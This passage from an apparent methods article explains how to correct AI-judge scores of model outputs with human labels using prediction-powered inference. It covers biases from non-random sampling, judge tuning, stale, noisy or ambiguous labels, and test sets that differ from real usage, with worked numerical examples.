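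Even a slight preference for certain outputs when choosing which to label can bias the estimates. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM, a set of conversations in which users rated every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between being in the sample and the user's rating was only 0.029. Yet the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. PPI did not fix the problem.

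A short formula explains why such a small correlation does so much damage. If a share f of all outputs have labels, then

error of the human average = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of the labels.

With a correlation of 0.029 and an f of 5%, the error is 0.13 standard deviations, or about 6 points in the running example. The average of 63 random labels has a standard error of the same size, so labelling 5% of a million outputs this way would be no more accurate.

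In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) calculate what human labels establish if we assume nothing about how the labelled answers were chosen. If people check 200 of 8,000 answers and pass 160, the overall pass rate could be anything from 2% to 99.5%, and only drawing the 200 at random justifies a narrower range.

Choi and colleagues also tested the correction on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled the groups at very different rates. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, although the model's confidence was often wrong. Weighting did make the estimates less precise. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The first design would need about 3.4 times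 as many labels to match the precision of the second.

### Checking for non-random labels

An evaluator can check whether the labelled outputs are a random sample by comparing the judge's average grade on them with its average on all outputs. In the complaint example, the judge passes 56% of the labelled outputs and 66% of all outputs, a difference of about three standard errors with 200 labels. This check can miss a biased sample. For example, if people label only easy outputs, the judge may still pass 66% of them.

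Arawjo's software runs checks of this kind. When estimating the average of a numeric score, it also raises the judge's weight, λ, toward 1 if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain. In the complaint example, this would move the corrected score from about 0.49 to 0.52, still well below 0.60.

Comparisons between models are less sensitive to non-random labelling. Arawjo repeated the simulations of corrected tests with non-random labels, meant to represent people who label suspicious or borderline items. The average false-positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 6.3%, compared with 15% to 17% for tests on raw judge scores, probably because a labelling habit that affects both groups equally cancels out in the comparison. In the worst settings, however, the false-positive rate reached 18% for the Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores, and 59% for the Friedman test, which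 ranks three or more conditions on each item. With random labels, no test exceeded 12.5%.

Arawjo considers corrected tests worthwhile even when random sampling is impossible, if researchers disclose the problem and prefer paired designs. Kawano and colleagues insist on known sampling probabilities, because researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether a model of the selection process is right. The stricter rule is safer for a single model's score, because there is no comparison between models in which the sampling bias could cancel.

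### Tuned judges and outdated labels

A random sample no longer represents the judge's errors once someone has used it to improve the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 24 of the 200 calibration outputs, and an evaluator reads its mistakes and rewrites the judge's instructions. The new instructions prevent 18 of those 24 errors, partly because they describe those cases, but they prevent only a quarter of such errors on other outputs.

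| | Calibration set | All other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful passes | 3% | 9% |
| Wrongful fails | 6% | 6% |
| Judge bias | −0.03 | +0.03 |

The new raw score is 0.63. Subtracting the measured bias of −0.03 gives 0.66, the same wrong score as before any correction, even though the judge has improved. The interval is also too narrow, because the judge appears to make fewer mistakes than it does. It would run from about 0.62 to 0.70 and exclude the true score.

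Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as adjusting the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements. Arawjo recommends a separate tuning set, which can come from a pilot study or from labelled outputs set aside before anyone looks at the data. If the judge then does badly on the calibration set, the evaluator can report the human labels alone, or improve the judge and check it on other labels.

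The labels must also come from the current version of the evaluated model. Suppose an update raises the running example's true score from 0.60 to 0.80 and the judge's error rates stay the same. The raw score rises to 0.78, and the judge's bias changes from +0.06 to −0.02. An evaluator who still subtracts 0.06 will report 0.72, a gain of 12 points instead of the true 20.

### Noise and bias in human labels

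The PPI estimate equals the average human label in expectation, so any bias in the human labels also biases the estimate. Random errors that average zero, like those in the WMT translation ratings, make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

Random errors in pass/fail labels don't cancel out. If a labeller randomly reverses 10% of labels, a model with a true score of 0.60 gets 0.58, and a model with a true score of 0.95 gets 0.86. The stronger model loses more because it has many more passes to reverse than fails. Taking the majority vote of three such labellers reduces the error rate to 2.8% and raises the stronger model's score to 0.92.

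Several labels per output also let researchers estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the Dawid–Skene model, which uses repeated labels to estimate each annotator's error rates and the most likely true labels together. The basic model assumes that annotators err independently, so if they all make the same mistake, its estimate of the true label can be wrong.

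Annotators share mistakes often enough to matter. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two annotators rated whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, and the correct answers were known. The annotators agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.90). Their combined rating was right on all 50 true matches but on only 82.7% of the 52 non-matches, with the other nine wrongly rated as matches.

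If people made errors at the same rates in a database where 10% of pairs truly match, they would label about 26% of the pairs as matches, and PPI estimates would centre on 26% whatever judge the evaluator used. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would only narrow the interval around 26%. An evaluator who knew the annotators' error rates could recover the 10% by applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to the human labels. But with specificity measured on only 52 pairs, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

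*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists other reasons to doubt human labels. People may defer to apparent authority or overlook misinformation. They also often disagree with one another and struggle with long or complex outputs.

### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes the rating instructions allow more than one answer, so a label is neither right nor wrong. A sarcastic comment, for example, could be read as toxic or as harmless. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, distinguish forced choice, in which the rater must pick one answer, from a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

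Suppose 20 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly harmless and 30 could be either. Human raters who have to pick one label call half of the unclear comments toxic, while the judge calls all of them toxic. The human rate is then 35% and the judge's is 50%. PPI reports 35% and treats the other 15 points as judge bias, even though the judge and the raters agree on which labels are reasonable for each comment. A company that wants to remove anything arguably toxic needs the 50% figure.

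Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't reveal raters' response sets unless the instructions tell raters how to resolve unclear cases. They tested how much this matters for choosing a judge, using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges chosen by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

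In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Mistral Small best matched people's filtering decisions on toxicity but came second to last when the researchers compared forced choices. For the fluency of summaries, using one common measure of agreement to choose the judge meant picking GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs.

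The researchers had no human response sets for these tasks, so they assumed a range of values, based on the judges' own behaviour, for how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The results therefore show how large the problem can be, not how large it usually is, and the models are old. The remedy takes little effort. Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it, or collecting response sets. Where forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating on about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

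Arawjo notes that PPI remains valid when raters disagree, as long as the labelled sample is random, but it can't make the raters agree. Arawjo advises using a judge only for qualities that people can rate with substantial agreement.

### Experts, crowdworkers and copied labels

The corrected score estimates the pass rate that the chosen human labellers would give. If crowdworkers would pass 70% of a model's medical answers and doctors would pass 60%, PPI with crowd labels will centre on 70%, even if the judge's raw score is 61%. The RAND study and the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, described earlier, found that AI judges sometimes grade at least as well as nonexperts. In such cases, correcting the judge with nonexpert labels can make its score less accurate.

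Arawjo suggests using crowdworkers' less reliable ratings as the cheap score instead, and correcting them with a random subset that experts label.

Crowdworkers also increasingly use AI tools without permission, which Arawjo mentions as a source of error. Suppose 30% of the labels in the running example come from a model that grades exactly as the judge does. The judge's apparent agreement with people then rises from 82% to 87%, and the correction weakens, so the corrected score rises from 0.60 to about 0.62.

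### When the judge is more accurate than people

A strong judge may notice errors that human graders miss, and correcting its score with their labels can then make the estimate worse. Suppose people wrongly pass a quarter of the running example's incorrect outputs, because those outputs are persuasive, and make no other mistakes. Their labels then average 0.70, although the true value is 0.60. A newer judge makes few mistakes, split evenly between wrongful passes and wrongful fails, so its raw score is 0.60. PPI would treat the 10-point difference as judge error and report 0.70, with an interval that excludes the true value.

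*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) observes that some gaps between people and AI judges come from human biases, and that corrections bring a judge closer to human preferences, not to an absolute standard. Whether human preferences are the right standard depends on the question. If a company wants to know which of two answers its customers prefer, the customers' choices are the right standard, however biased. But the average human label is only an opinion about whether a legal memo is correct.

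When an AI judge and a person disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. To show that the judge is more accurate, an evaluator needs a standard independent of both, such as an answer key, a computer-checked proof, a test that runs the code or a later event that settles the question. The judge and the people would grade the same outputs without seeing that standard. The evaluator would then compare their wrongful passes and wrongful fails separately, because the more accurate grader can still have the larger bias.

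Choi and colleagues checked AI judges against an answer key. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, making more than 400,000 judgments. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. Since GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, a judge that marked every answer correct would have done almost as well. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, about 70% of GPT-5.5's judgments were right. No people graded these answers, so the results don't show whether the judges would beat human graders. But a capable 2026 model can often be wrong on difficult questions, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the model is right when people disagree with it.

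Later events can be a poor standard when they are human decisions. One of Arawjo's data sets comes from an AI reviewer that predicted which of 18,322 papers the machine-learning conference ICLR would accept. It was right 55.5% of the time. In the sample Arawjo used, predicting that every paper would be rejected would have been right about 72% of the time. The AI reviewer therefore predicted the conference's decisions badly, but these figures don't show whether it or the conference was the better judge of research.

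For outputs that nobody can check mechanically, an evaluator can have experts spend more time on a sample. In the running example, the judge and the human labellers disagree on about 36 of 200 outputs. The experts should review those and a random sample of the other 164, where the judge and the labellers may have made the same mistake. Before deciding, they should not know who gave which grade or see the judge's reasoning. In the 2023 study of GPT-4 as a judge, about a third of voters who disagreed with it were willing to change their choice after reading its explanation, which could mean that GPT-4 was right or only that it was persuasive.

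If the experts mostly side with the judge, their verdicts should replace the original labels, weighted to account for each output's chance of review. The evaluator still has a reason to correct the judge, because even a judge that is better than people can be biased, and measuring that bias requires a more reliable standard.

### Test items and real use

Even with random sampling and sound labels, a corrected interval is valid only for the population the test items came from. Fiedler states that the results of the MMLU-Pro comparisons extend beyond those particular questions only if the questions represent some broader population.

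Suppose a test consists of 80% factual questions and 20% programming tasks, and a model scores 0.90 on the factual questions and 0.50 on the programming tasks. Its overall score is 0.82, and a careful evaluator might report an interval from 0.80 to 0.84. But if half of users' requests are programming tasks, the score that matters to them is 0.70.

An evaluator who knows the real mix of requests can reweight the scores, but this requires a reliable score for each kind of task, often estimated from few labels. Kawano and colleagues' method moves each imprecise score toward the value that the other categories suggest, and moves it further where labels are scarce. On a public benchmark and on real conversations, this gave more accurate scores than applying PPI to each category separately. Reweighting can't account for requests that the test doesn't contain, and neither the judge's grades nor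 the human labels measure how the model handles them.
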